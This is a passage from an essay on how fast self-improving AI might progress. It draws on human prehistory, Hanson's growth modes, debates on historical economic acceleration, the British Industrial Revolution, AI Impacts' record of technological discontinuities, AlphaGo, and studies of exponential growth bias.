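Lambert can expect both friction and upheaval because r determines only whether the loop keeps accelerating by itself. Its initial speed depends on k, which would rise sharply if AI suddenly supplied far more research labour than people ever had. Ord gives the simplest case, in which AI makes everything happen ten times as fast without changing the shape of the curve, so there is no explosion in the mathematical sense.

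The speed-up can be very large even if it fades. Suppose AI's ability has doubled every year because people kept adding staff and chips. AI then takes over the research and works ten times as fast, so the next doubling takes about five weeks. Nobody adds any more chips, and r is 0.8, so each doubling takes 15% longer than the last. This loop fails the economists' test because growth slows from the first day. But ability rises about 95-fold in the first year, compared with twofold the year before. It takes about six years for the pace to fall back to one doubling a year, and by then ability has risen 100,000-fold, compared with about 66-fold at the old pace.

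This example assumes that AI takes over all the research at once. If it took over the same work gradually over a decade, as Christiano expects, some of the easier discoveries would be made before AI replaced the last human researchers, and progress in the fastest year would be less extreme. When r is below 1, how quickly laboratories hand over the work therefore matters more, because progress won't accelerate later to make up for a slow start.

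## How earlier transitions looked to those who lived through them

The equations describe how fast AI might improve, but not what people would notice as it did. Earlier transitions offer some evidence about what people notice. Our ancestors acquired cumulative culture, later took up farming, and in the last three centuries built an industrial economy. These changes were enormous, but the people living through them may not have been able to see them happening.

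### Apes and toolmakers

Yudkowsky's comparison of chimpanzees with humans holds only if a modest change to the brain had vast effects. The two species' common ancestor lived perhaps six or seven million years ago, which is recent by evolutionary standards.

Copying is one way a small change could matter so much. Suppose each learner has a 90% chance of picking up a skill correctly from the one before. On average, the chain breaks at the tenth learner. At 95% it breaks at the twentieth, and at 99% at the hundredth. The arithmetic is the same as for the nearly critical pile. The biologists Hannah Lewis and Kevin Laland found in simulations that accurate copying helps culture build up more than new invention does. A species whose memory and attention improved steadily might have almost no culture for a long time and then develop a great deal of it.

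Hanson doubts that the brain changed in a single large step. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a 2019 interview, he says research on human uniqueness points to several modest improvements rather than a new architecture. Such improvements would have been gradual, but their effect could still have been abrupt.

In Europe, art, ornaments and finely made bone tools appear quite suddenly between about 50,000 and 40,000 years ago, and many researchers called this the human revolution. Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks disputed this interpretation in "The revolution that wasn't" (2000), citing African evidence of blades, ground pigment, bone points, fishing and long-distance exchange tens of thousands of years earlier, at different sites and different times. They argued that the European record looks abrupt because people developed these practices slowly in Africa and then brought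 them to Europe. Neanderthals might well have experienced the arrival of these practices as a break, but the people who brought them had no reason to.

Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, counted the steps in ancient methods of making stone tools. They compared these with tools made by other primates, tools made by inexperienced humans, and flakes struck at random, none of which took more than about six steps. Our ancestors' methods stayed within that range until 1.8 million years ago. They took four to seven steps for the next 1.2 million years, and five to eighteen from about 600,000 years ago. Paige and Perreault conclude that people had by then begun to use methods too complex for one person to invent alone. ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024) adds that hearths,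 controlled fire and stone blades fixed to handles appear in the same period.

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich prefers an earlier date. DeLong's *What Is Man That Thou Art Mindful of Him?* quotes passages from Henrich's 2016 book, *The Secret of Our Success*, in which he suggests that culture probably became cumulative more than a million years ago. One of his examples is Gesher Benot Ya'aqov, a site in Israel where people 750,000 years ago controlled fire, caught at least nine types of fish, and made tools from giant stone slabs they had carried from a distant quarry. The two dates are compatible, because culture could have built up in hunting, cooking or woodwork long before it showed in the number of steps needed to make a stone tool.

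No one living at either date could have noticed the change. The most complex toolmaking methods went from seven steps to eighteen over 600,000 years, or about 24,000 generations, which averages one extra step every 2,000 generations or so. The changes may have come in bursts, but most people would still have used much the same tools as their grandparents.

Christiano replied to Yudkowsky that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology. This applies especially to culture, because a language is no use to the only animal that speaks it, and an animal that teaches its neighbours may gain little. Culture could therefore appear abruptly as a by-product of other abilities. Similarly, a physics student who has spent years learning related mathematics may pick up abstract algebra in a few weeks, and someone who tested only her algebra would see a sudden leap.

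Human evolution is a weaker guide to AI because nobody was breeding our ancestors for progress towards technology, but it is still relevant. Even if someone had bred monkeys for that purpose, culture might have done them little good until they could copy each other accurately, so their progress might still have been sudden.

AI would also join an accumulation of knowledge already under way, whereas early humans went from accumulating almost none to accumulating some. On the other hand, AI could pass on what it had learned by copying itself exactly, so knowledge need never be lost between one learner and the next. Human prehistory doesn't show how much difference that would make.

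### Hanson's growth modes

Farming and industry left records that economists can at least try to measure. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (2000) fitted curves to 54 estimates of world output over two million years. For most of that time, the estimates come from guesses about population, since nearly everyone lived close to subsistence. Hanson found that a few growth modes, each with a steady doubling time, described the series well. The table gives his results for two ways of combining the modes, and the lengths of the changeovers from his IEEE Spectrum article, *Economics Of The Singularity*.

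| Growth mode | Doubling time, simple sum | Doubling time, Hanson's preferred fit | Changeover to this mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 230,000 years | 224,000 years | – |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years | A few millennia |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years | A few centuries |

The simple sum also needs a term with a doubling time of 58 years to bridge the gap between farming and industry. Hanson's preferred fit avoids this extra term by allowing the transition to a new growth mode to be either sharp or gradual. Its doubling time of 6.3 years applies only to the new mode, and world output as a whole had not reached that pace.

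On a graph of two million years, these changeovers look sudden. Hanson points out that each took much less time than the economy had previously needed to double. But the change to farming still took a few millennia, or about a hundred generations. A population of 10,000 foragers that doubled every quarter of a million years would gain less than one person in thirty years. The same number of farmers, doubling every 900 years, would gain about 230, but one bad harvest or epidemic could hide that growth. People could only have noticed farming's effects locally, for example when farmers moved into a valley and the game disappeared.

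Industry took over in a few centuries, or about ten generations, which was less time than the economy had been taking to double. If the same were true of the next transition, it would take less than fifteen years, and most people who saw it begin would live to see it end. That earlier transitions felt gradual is therefore little reason to expect the next one to feel gradual.

Hanson infers that if the next growth mode were faster than industry by about the same factor as earlier modes were faster than their predecessors, the economy would double every one to three weeks. The abstract of his December 2000 version gives a doubling time of days. In one illustration, the new mode first has a noticeable effect in 2041, when it raises the growth rate by 6%. For an economy that doubles every fifteen years, that is a rise from about 4.7% to 5.0% a year, which many statisticians would dismiss as an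 ordinary good year. By 2047, the economy has grown by a larger factor than it did between two million BC and 2040.

That illustration assumes a changeover as smooth as the industrial one. Hanson thinks farming took over more sharply because it competed with hunting for the same land and labour, while industry and farming helped each other. Factories made better ploughs, and better ploughs freed workers for factories. The industrial comparison fits AI better if it mostly makes human workers more productive, but the changeover could be sharper than in Hanson's illustration if AI mostly replaces them. He expects machines with human-level abilities to replace people in a great many jobs at once.

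Hanson's forecast rests on only two or three transitions, which is an obvious weakness. He tested the method by using only data up to 1900. The simple sum predicted that output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold. His preferred fit predicted only 22-fold, because it dated the full arrival of industry to 2060 instead of 2020. He concludes that the method estimates speeds better than dates. Some of its dates for the next transition, such as 1976 and 1996, had already passed when he published them. Hanson admits that a doubling time of weeks sounds fantastic, but replies that an accurate forecast of farming or industry would have sounded just as fantastic beforehand.

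### One curve or several

Other writers think growth has been one long acceleration rather than a series of separate modes. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to two thousand years of population estimates. They predicted, evidently as a joke, that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer applied a similar curve to a million years of estimates. He argued that growth accelerated because more people have more ideas, and better ideas allow the world to support more people.

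In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, built a more careful version. He used estimates of world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019 and allowed for random shocks, such as an early invention or a plague, whose effects carry forward. In his technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, he estimates that each doubling of output has raised the growth rate by about 46%. In the equation for self-improving AI, that would correspond to an r of about 1.55, well within the range of singular growth. His median date for infinite output is 2047, which he treats as a sign that the world economy may be unstable rather than a literal forecast.

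On a suitably scaled graph, Roodman's curve makes the agricultural and industrial revolutions look like what he calls "gentle ripples". To test whether the industrial one was really so gentle, he fitted the model to data up to 1700 and simulated many possible futures. Actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of them. When he repeated the test for 1870 and 1913, output was again above the 90th percentile, even though the model now included the earlier growth. He concludes that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past, and he has since said he is open to the idea that growth accelerates in episodes.

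If growth did follow one curve, an observer with good enough figures could have seen the acceleration coming. The Slate Star Codex post *1960* imagines an ancient Egyptian economist using modern methods to plot a trend that heads for infinity in roughly our own time. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* reports a more modest version of this result. Growth between about 0 and 500 CE implies an infinite economy some time between 1700 and 2000, growth between 500 and 1000 implies one around 2100, and most later periods imply one in the late twentieth century.

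The imaginary Egyptian would have had no such figures, and probably no one has them now. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel traced Kremer's estimates for 10,000 to 400 BC to what seems to be a single speculative paragraph in an older book. He found very little evidence that growth had been accelerating steadily before industrialisation. He argues that a single transition in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution fits the evidence at least as well, though he thinks we should admit considerable ignorance.

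Christiano agreed about the data in his reply and showed that the case for acceleration depends on them. If the economy grew fivefold between the year 1 and 1700, the same rate over the previous ten thousand years would have multiplied it 13,000 times. That is far more than anyone believes, so growth must have sped up. But if the economy only doubled between the year 1 and 1500, the same rate would have multiplied it about a hundredfold in the earlier period, which is plausible, so growth need not have sped up. An error of 50% in the population for the year 1 could account for much of the difference between these estimates.

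Without that evidence, Christiano still prefers continuous acceleration because it is a simpler model and a few exponentials are a poor fit to the data since 1500, which are more reliable. Garfinkel gives more weight to how growth worked in each period. Foragers could not accumulate much capital, farming societies relied on plants and animals for nearly all their energy, and industrial societies have fossil fuels and organised research. Christiano answers that a long list of causes makes a sudden change less likely unless something made them all change together. Garfinkel mentions the historian Robert Allen's explanation, in which trade raised English wages, high wages and cheap coal made labour-saving machines worthwhile, and the machines led to further research. In *A note on historical economic growth*, Holden Karnofsky, who had used the accelerating curve in his own arguments, calls the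 evidence for it reasonable but ambiguous.

If researchers with two centuries of scholarship cannot tell whether growth was speeding up in 1400, nobody in 1400 could have known. The local evidence is a little clearer. Garfinkel reports radiocarbon studies in which some regional populations grew rapidly for a time, often after intensive farming began there. He gives about a one-in-three chance that these studies can't distinguish the two views, and Christiano trusts them even less. But if they are right, farming arrived as a series of regional surges that a world average would smooth out.

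### What the British noticed

Britain between about 1760 and 1850 is the closest precedent for AI arriving in a modern society. It had newspapers, banks, universities, large companies and scientific societies, the kinds of institution that sceptics regard as a collective intelligence. Its writers left plenty of evidence of what they thought was happening.

Historians used to believe that the whole British economy surged during the Industrial Revolution. In 1962 Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole estimated that output per person grew by 1.61% a year between 1801 and 1831. Nicholas Crafts reduced the figure to 0.52% in 1985. Over thirty years, the first rate produces a gain of about 61% and the second about 17%. Knick Harley had already found that older measures of industrial output gave too much weight to cotton and iron, which grew much faster than other industries. In 1992 Crafts and Harley jointly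 defended the lower figures. Maxine Berg and Pat Hudson objected that national averages concealed radical changes in particular regions, industries and kinds of work. Both sides can be right, because an industry can transform a town while it is still too small to have much effect on the national average.

The slower growth bears on whether the leading economists of the time recognised the Industrial Revolution at all, a question historians have asked. Adam Smith published *The Wealth of Nations* in 1776, the year James Watt's improved steam engines went into commercial use. Watt had kept a workshop at the University of Glasgow while Smith taught there. Yet Smith's best-known example of efficient manufacturing is a pin factory that relied on the division of labour, and he expected a country would eventually acquire all the wealth its land and situation allowed. He also wrote that the British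 population was "not supposed to double in less than five hundred years", but it doubled in the fifty years after the 1801 census.

Thomas Malthus opened his *Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798) by observing that recent discoveries, the spread of knowledge and the French Revolution had convinced "many able men" that they were approaching "a period big with the most important changes". He then argued that population growth would defeat their most ambitious hopes. David Ricardo took machines seriously enough to add a chapter on them to the 1821 edition of his *Principles*, where he conceded that they could harm workers. But he still expected growth to slow and eventually stop as farmers had to use poorer land.

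The historian E. A. Wrigley argues that Smith, Malthus and Ricardo reasoned well about an economy that got its food, its raw materials and most of its energy from the land. They described their own time reasonably well but did not foresee how far coal would loosen the limits set by land, and they were badly wrong about the next few decades. On Crafts's figures, average incomes had given them little reason to expect such a change. In *Additive Growth*, Philippon (2023) finds that yearly gains in productivity rose around 1650, 1830 and 1930, and stayed fairly constant in between. If he is right, the three economists published their main works between two of these increases.

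Even basic facts were hard to establish. England's population grew substantially between 1688 and 1780, but nobody could prove it until Britain held its first census in 1801. In 1780 Richard Price, a respected writer on insurance and public finance, argued that the population had fallen over that period. No government department calculated national output, so people had to judge changes in the economy from tax records, trade figures and what they saw on their travels.

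What people saw of the Industrial Revolution as it happened depended on where they looked. British mills used roughly fifty times as much raw cotton in 1830 as in the early 1770s. Patrick Colquhoun, a magistrate who compiled economic statistics, wrote in 1814 that the speed of British manufacturing's progress over the previous thirty years "exceeds all credibility". A year later, the mill owner Robert Owen warned that the spread of manufacturing was giving the people a new character. In 1829 the essayist Thomas Carlyle called his time the "Mechanical Age", and in 1845 Friedrich Engels, whose family owned a cotton business in Manchester, wrote of an industrial revolution. The phrase became common in English only in the 1880s, after Arnold Toynbee's lectures on the subject.

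Many workers noticed the Industrial Revolution without needing statistics or a name for it. From 1811, the Luddites broke the machines they blamed for taking their work and lowering their wages. According to a standard series of estimates, Britain had about 240,000 handloom cotton weavers in the 1820s and about 43,000 in 1850. A weaver who started work in 1815 could have seen his trade largely disappear before he was fifty. The break would have been obvious to him, but a clerk in a cathedral city might have noticed little until the railway arrived.

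At least one contemporary also made a good forecast. In 1830 Thomas Macaulay, an essayist and later a historian, suggested that by 1930 the British Isles might have fifty million people, all much better off than the English of his day, and that every house might have machines that worked on principles not yet discovered. The population in 1930 was about 49 million. Macaulay noticed that people in 1720 would have found a true description of 1830 as hard to believe as *Gulliver's Travels*, and he expected the next century to be equally surprising. He had no theory of growth, and his method would have failed in most earlier centuries, when very little usually changed.

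Richard Arkwright opened his first water-powered cotton mill in 1771, more than forty years before Colquhoun and Owen described a general transformation. Britain still had time to respond because the transformation was continuing. Parliament limited children's working hours in cotton mills in 1819 and appointed factory inspectors in 1833. The same delay would outlast a transition that took less than fifteen years. Governments now publish economic figures every quarter, and AI companies test their systems as they build them, so people should recognise a change sooner, but passing laws and retraining workers have not sped up nearly as much.

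Total output is also a poor place to look for early signs. Hanson notes that the number of scientific journals had been doubling about every fifteen years since roughly 1750, when the world economy still took about a century to double. Someone counting journals in 1780 could have measured a growth rate close to the one the whole economy would reach much later. Hanson thinks this only weakly suggests that organised science drove industrial growth. An observer in 1780 would also have had no good reason to pick journals over anything else that was growing quickly, and most things that outgrow the economy eventually slow down.

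## How often technologies have jumped ahead of their trends

*Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), by Katja Grace's team at AI Impacts, looks at individual technologies instead of total output. The team wanted to know how often a technology had jumped ahead of its earlier trend, as a starting point for judging whether AI will.

The researchers collected about ninety suggestions by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty, and searching Google Images for graphs with abrupt turns. They dropped many of these because they could not find data. They completed 21 case studies covering 38 trends, such as the height of buildings, the price of books and the temperature at which materials superconduct.

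AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* illustrates how the team measured jumps. Suppose a quantity had been rising by 2 units a year, stood at 600 five years ago, and is now 800. It has made 100 years' progress at the old rate in five years, so the jump is worth 95 years. A century's worth of catching up after a century of stagnation does not count, because it only returns the quantity to its trend. The team called a jump large if it was worth at least 100 years, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to fall well outside it.

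Of the 38 trends, 20 had a jump of at least ten years and 12 had one that was both large and robust. Ten events caused all the large, robust jumps.

| Event | What improved | Jump, in years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| *Great Eastern*, launched 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 |
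| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of a bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per weight | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
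| YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Temperature of superconduction | 140 |

### Seven thousand years in one bomb

Engineers compare explosives by the weight of TNT needed to match a given weight of each. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) gives rounded figures in which this ratio rose from about 0.5 to 2 over a thousand years, before the first nuclear weapons raised it to about 4,500. The earlier rise was one doubling every 500 years. Getting from 2 to 4,500 takes about eleven more doublings, or roughly 5,600 years at that pace. The detailed calculation in AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* gives about 7,000 years, and over 3,000 on other assumptions about the trend. If the rounded figures had followed a straight line, the jump would equal three million years of progress. The number of years therefore depends heavily on the choice of curve, but it is in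 the thousands or more on all of these.

AI Impacts found no clear sign that the first nuclear weapons made explosions cheaper. In 2014 dollars, the energy of a ton of TNT cost about $10,400 from TNT itself and $5,600 from ammonium nitrate. The same energy cost about $16,800 from one more early plutonium bomb, or $111,000 including the bombs' share of the Manhattan Project. The comparison is rough because the conventional prices leave out the rest of the bomb. AI Impacts also had too few earlier prices to establish a trend. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* estimates that by 1950, when the United States had more than a hundred nuclear weapons, they cost about a tenth as much as firebombing per person killed.

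Judged by the price of its explosive power, the atomic bomb might have seemed no advance in 1945. But one 20-kiloton bomb had the explosive energy of 2,000 aircraft loads of ten tons of TNT, a difference any general would have noticed. Price is the better guide to what a country could afford, and power per weight is the better guide to what one aircraft could do to a city. The smooth trend in price therefore doesn't show that the jump in power per weight was an illusion.

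AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests a reason for the difference. People care a great deal about cost, so they search hard for small improvements and usually find them. Few people could have made small improvements to nuclear weapons, because even physicists generally thought such weapons impossible until a few years before 1945. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, points out that Yudkowsky compares AI to a different jump, that of a single nuclear pile going critical, whereas the jump in weapons came mainly from the gap between chemical and nuclear energy.

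### What the sample can show

The team found a large, robust jump in 32% of trends, but they had looked for abrupt cases, so they treat that figure as a loose upper bound on how often technologies jump in general. In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, Nuño Sempere looked at a separate set of 50 technologies and judged that 12 had "big" discontinuities. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that a stricter study would confirm a third of those as large and robust, which would make the share 8%.

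Jumps were also much more common in measures that mattered less. The 16 trends that tracked a feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 jumps each, while the other 22 averaged 0.7. The Paris Gun fired shells about 25 miles into the air, but it was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city and wore out its barrels quickly. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but it never filled its holds and lost money for years. This pattern supports Christiano's view that competition smooths progress on what people pay for.

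The *Great Eastern* also shows how much the size of a jump can depend on the assumed curve. The Royal Navy's largest ships had been growing along a roughly hyperbolic curve that would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s. Measured against that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early, instead of 400. The hyperbolic growth did not continue, and by many measures nobody built a larger ship for forty years.

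Some of the most famous inventions caused no clear jump. American deaths from syphilis were already falling when penicillin arrived, and it did not make them drop abruptly. Its predecessor seems to have been about as effective, though much more unpleasant to take. Eli Whitney's cotton gin may have been 10 to 25 years ahead of the trend, but the earlier records are too poor to be sure. People can evidently regard an invention as revolutionary even when the obvious measures of it did not change abruptly, so a count of jumps may miss many developments that seem like discontinuities.

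Some of these jumps may have mattered little at first. The 1858 transatlantic telegraph cable took 16 hours to send a 98-word message and failed after about a month. A ship would have been faster for a message of more than 1,400 words. *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, a later AI Impacts post, argues that the first version of a new device is nearly always this poor, because its builders sacrifice everything else to make it work at all. Nuclear weapons were an exception, partly because their materials were too scarce to use on a useless prototype. AI laboratories can build many prototypes, which fits Christiano's expectation that weaker versions will come first.

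### The dispute over AlphaGo

Only two of the 38 trends concern AI, and neither contains a jump of ten years. The ratings of the best chess programs rose so smoothly between 1984 and 2018 that a point four years ahead of the trend stands out. AlexNet, a neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012, was only a few years ahead, though the trend before it covered just two years. The investigation did not include Go, the case people argue about most.

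In October 2015 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, five games to nil. No program had previously beaten a professional on a full-sized board without a handicap. DeepMind announced the result in January 2016, and in March AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, four games to one. Rémi Coulom, who designed the rival program Crazy Stone, had expected such a victory to take another decade. The president of the British Go Association called the first win a "large, sudden jump in strength" (quoted in Brundage, *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, 2016).

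Brundage thought AlphaGo's advance was less sudden than it looked. DeepMind had put 15 to 20 people on the project, while Facebook's Go program had one or two. The largest version of AlphaGo ran on 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics chips, far more than any earlier Go program had used. A version with 48 processors and one graphics chip was only slightly better than the best existing programs, which were also improving quickly. In 2011 the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend and predicted superhuman Go in four years, which was about a year off. But progress then slowed, so the same method applied in 2014 would probably have given a later date.

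The rise also looks steadier in the ratings that DeepMind (2017) published for successive versions. These use the Elo scale, on which a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning.

| Program | Approximate rating | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone | 1,900 | – |
| AlphaGo, against Fan Hui | 3,100 | 1,200 |
| AlphaGo, against Lee Sedol | 3,700 | 600 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,800 | 1,100 |
| AlphaGo Zero | Over 5,000 | Over 200 |

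On this curve, the victory over Lee is an unremarkable point in a two-year climb. But the first gain is still the largest, and it corresponds to odds of a thousand to one. DeepMind's ratings make progress after AlphaGo's first win look gradual, but they do not account for the gap between AlphaGo and everyone else's programs. They also leave out designs DeepMind tried and abandoned. *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff*, a page on a personal wiki, raises the question of how good the second-best attempt was, which would help show whether the developers saw a jump. The older trend is uncertain too. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* repeats a warning that early ratings are poor because programs rarely played in human tournaments.

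Christiano, the best-known gradualist, and Yudkowsky discussed the same evidence in their 2021 debate. Christiano at first put the 2017 version about five or six years ahead of the trend, then revised this to about ten after recalculating. Yudkowsky suspected that people had found a measure that made the result look predictable in hindsight, but Christiano replied that his graph of the earlier trend dated from 2014. Ten years only just meets AI Impacts' threshold for a jump, though it is a long time in Go programming.

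Differences in effort partly explain the contrast with chess. Programmers had worked on chess for decades, whereas Go had received little investment until DeepMind took it on with a large team and a lot of hardware. AI research now receives heavy investment, which makes that kind of jump less likely. But AlphaGo Zero also learned Go from scratch by playing against itself, and surpassed every earlier version of AlphaGo within 40 days. Christiano agreed that if AI improved AI in the same way, progress would be extremely fast. Much of AI research, however, lacks feedback as clear as winning or losing a game.

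### Applying the record to AI research

Across the 38 trends, large and robust jumps occurred at an average rate of 0.001 per trend per year, or about 1% a decade. Most of the jumps came after 1800, so the modern rate may be higher, but the sample is biased towards abrupt cases, which inflates the estimate. Anyone who knew only that AI was a technology should therefore not expect a century's progress on a particular measure to arrive in one step. Shah and colleagues cite this record to support their assumption that AI progress will be approximately continuous.

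Self-improving AI could transform the world without such a jump. If it made research ten times as fast overnight, and someone measured the results once a year, the first measurement would show ten years' progress at the old rate. That is nine years more than expected, just below the smallest jump that AI Impacts would report. After two or three more measurements, the team would probably treat the faster pace as the new trend under its method, so the change could go unrecorded as a jump.

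Changes in the growth rate are a closer comparison, and they were common. Grace found sharp ones in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. The record temperature for superconductors, for example, had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year, but from 1987 it rose by 5.7 degrees a year. The faster pace does not always last. The Egyptians raised the height of their tallest pyramid from 62.5 metres to 146.5 metres in about a century, and nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years.

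None of these inventions could take over the work of inventing, which is the main reason to doubt that their record applies to self-improving AI. Printing perhaps came closest, since it helped researchers learn from one another. The number of books produced in Western Europe had been doubling every 104 years and began doubling every 43 soon after the printing press arrived, but there was no robust jump in the number itself. Computers are a more direct example of tools that improve themselves, yet hardware progress stayed smooth. Both cases favour the gradualists, although people still did most of the thinking.

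For now, past technologies are a reasonable, if weak, starting point for guessing the size of each step in AI development. A reader of *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* objected to using them this way, arguing that people could have learned far more about the power of a nuclear weapon from measurements of atomic masses than from any trend in conventional explosives. He is right about the bomb, since physicists could calculate how much energy fission would release, but nobody can yet make a comparable calculation for AI that does research.

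Some of the jumps were also predictable from trends that few people were watching. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it can cross the Atlantic only if it starts at about 7,000 knots, many times the speed of 1950s aircraft. The first missile with enough range was certain to break the speed record by a huge margin. People could have predicted this by plotting rockets separately, but a plot of only the fastest crossings showed aircraft improving slowly until 1957. AI research may have a similar threshold if one stage still has to wait for people, so tracking the tasks people still do would give the best warning.

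## How well people judge accelerating change

AI Impacts looked for jumps by plotting trends, but most people who live through a change just compare what they see with what they expected. Psychologists have studied how well people form such expectations when something compounds. Nearly all the experiments concern savings, epidemics or the weather, so applying the results to AI takes some care.

### Guesses about compound growth

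In 1975 the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people a pollution index that read 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in five successive years, and asked them to estimate its value five years later. Each figure is about 2.7 times the one before, so at that rate the index would reach about 22,000. Nine out of ten people guessed less than half that, and two-thirds guessed less than a tenth. Psychologists call this tendency to underestimate compounding "exponential growth bias".

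Wagenaar and Timmers (1978), in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, summarised the earlier results with a simple model. In this model, people continue the series by multiplying, but their multiplier is far too small. If the true multiplier is e^b, theirs is about e^(βb), with β typically below 0.2. For the pollution index, a β of 0.2 means multiplying by 1.22 a year instead of 2.7. This gives about 400 after five years, less than the 613 reached by adding the last year's gain of 93 five times. Wagenaar and Timmers also found that showing people more of the series did not help.

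The bias also affects how people see growth they have just lived through. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three studies of Americans recruited online in late March 2020, when coronavirus cases were rising rapidly. In the first, people estimated the total number of cases on each of the previous five days. On average, their estimates rose in almost a straight line, too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and they underestimated the growth by 45.7%. Someone who remembers the growth as nearly linear and then learns the true latest figure might well conclude that something has suddenly changed.

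In another of the studies, all participants learned the current number of cases and that it was doubling every three days. They then estimated the number fifteen days later, when five doublings would have multiplied it by 32. People who first estimated the number at three-day intervals gave final figures 173% higher than people who estimated only the final number. They were also more willing to support social distancing and a lockdown, so underestimating the growth affected what people wanted governments to do.

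A recent experiment suggests that exponential growth bias is as common as ever. Foltice (2025), in *Exponential Growth Bias in an Inflationary World*, asked 354 American adults to estimate, first without a calculator, how much $30,000 would grow to in a savings account at a fixed rate of interest. The straight-line column shows what the account would hold if it paid interest only on the original $30,000.

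| Interest rate and period | Correct balance | Straight line | Median guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% for 15 years | $62,368 | $52,500 | $55,000 |
| 10% for 15 years | $125,317 | $75,000 | $79,500 |
| 5% for 30 years | $129,658 | $75,000 | $81,500 |
| 10% for 30 years | $523,482 | $120,000 | $125,000 |

The median guess is always slightly above the straight line, so the error grows with the amount of compounding, from 12% in the first row to 76% in the last. When people could use a calculator, the median answer to the last question rose to $300,000, but only 39% got it right. Foltice did not pay people for accuracy, so some may have been careless. But Lammers and colleagues note that earlier researchers found the bias even when they paid for correct answers, and among people who were good at mathematics.

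The savings question also helps answer an objection to the 1975 task. Growth usually slows down eventually, so it is sensible to expect that a pollution index will stop multiplying by 2.7 every year. AI may be such a case. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to the data METR had published by early 2026 and concluded that the steepest part was already over. But people also underestimated savings growing at a fixed interest rate and case numbers from the previous week, which a future slowdown could not affect, so caution about the future cannot be the whole explanation.

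How growth is presented makes a large difference to how well people judge it. *Intuition and exponential growth* (2021) reports a much smaller bias when people are told how long a quantity takes to double than when they are told its growth rate. Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, found that people did considerably better with a falling series than with a rising one. A report that AI can do a task for a third of last year's price may therefore mislead people less than an equivalent report that a dollar buys three times as much AI. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, tested 521 people and found that they extended straight lines precisely and with little bias, so a general difficulty with reading graphs does not fully explain their errors with exponential growth.

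### Forecasts of AI progress

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) applies the same idea to AI, quoting the physicist Albert Bartlett's complaint that humanity's greatest shortcoming is its inability to understand the exponential function. The forecasting contests described in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) come closest to testing this. In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, asked professional forecasters to predict AI's scores on two difficult tests. They expected AI to solve about 13% of a set of competition mathematics problems by mid-2022, and it solved about 50%. In a second contest, for 2023, the forecasters' predictions were again too low, and those of AI experts were even lower.

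The contests are imperfect evidence of exponential growth bias, because a test score capped at 100% cannot keep growing exponentially and the forecasters had far more to go on than past scores. But the contests do bear on the sceptics' point that civilisation is not a single mind. Firms and governments employ statisticians, who need not make the mistakes of someone guessing a bank balance in their head. Steinhardt's forecasters were skilled, had time to research their answers and pooled their judgements, and the speed of progress still surprised them.

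### A break that is not in the data

People who underestimate growth will be surprised by it, but they may not see it as a break. In *Binary climate data heightens perceived impact of climate change* (2025), Liu, Snell and colleagues tested whether people see sudden changes in a steady trend. They told 766 people in the United States about a fictional town known for its cold winters and for skating on the local lake. About half saw a graph of the town's average winter temperatures from 1939 to 2019, and the others saw a graph showing only whether the lake had frozen each year. The researchers made the trend equally strong in both graphs.

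People who saw the lake's record rated the town's climate impact 7.5 on average on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with 6.6 for people who saw the temperatures. They also thought the temperature had changed more (7.3 against 6.6), though they had seen no temperatures. These differences are modest, since individual ratings typically varied by about two points either side of the average. The differences held up when another 235 people saw records from real lakes (7.8 against 6.7).

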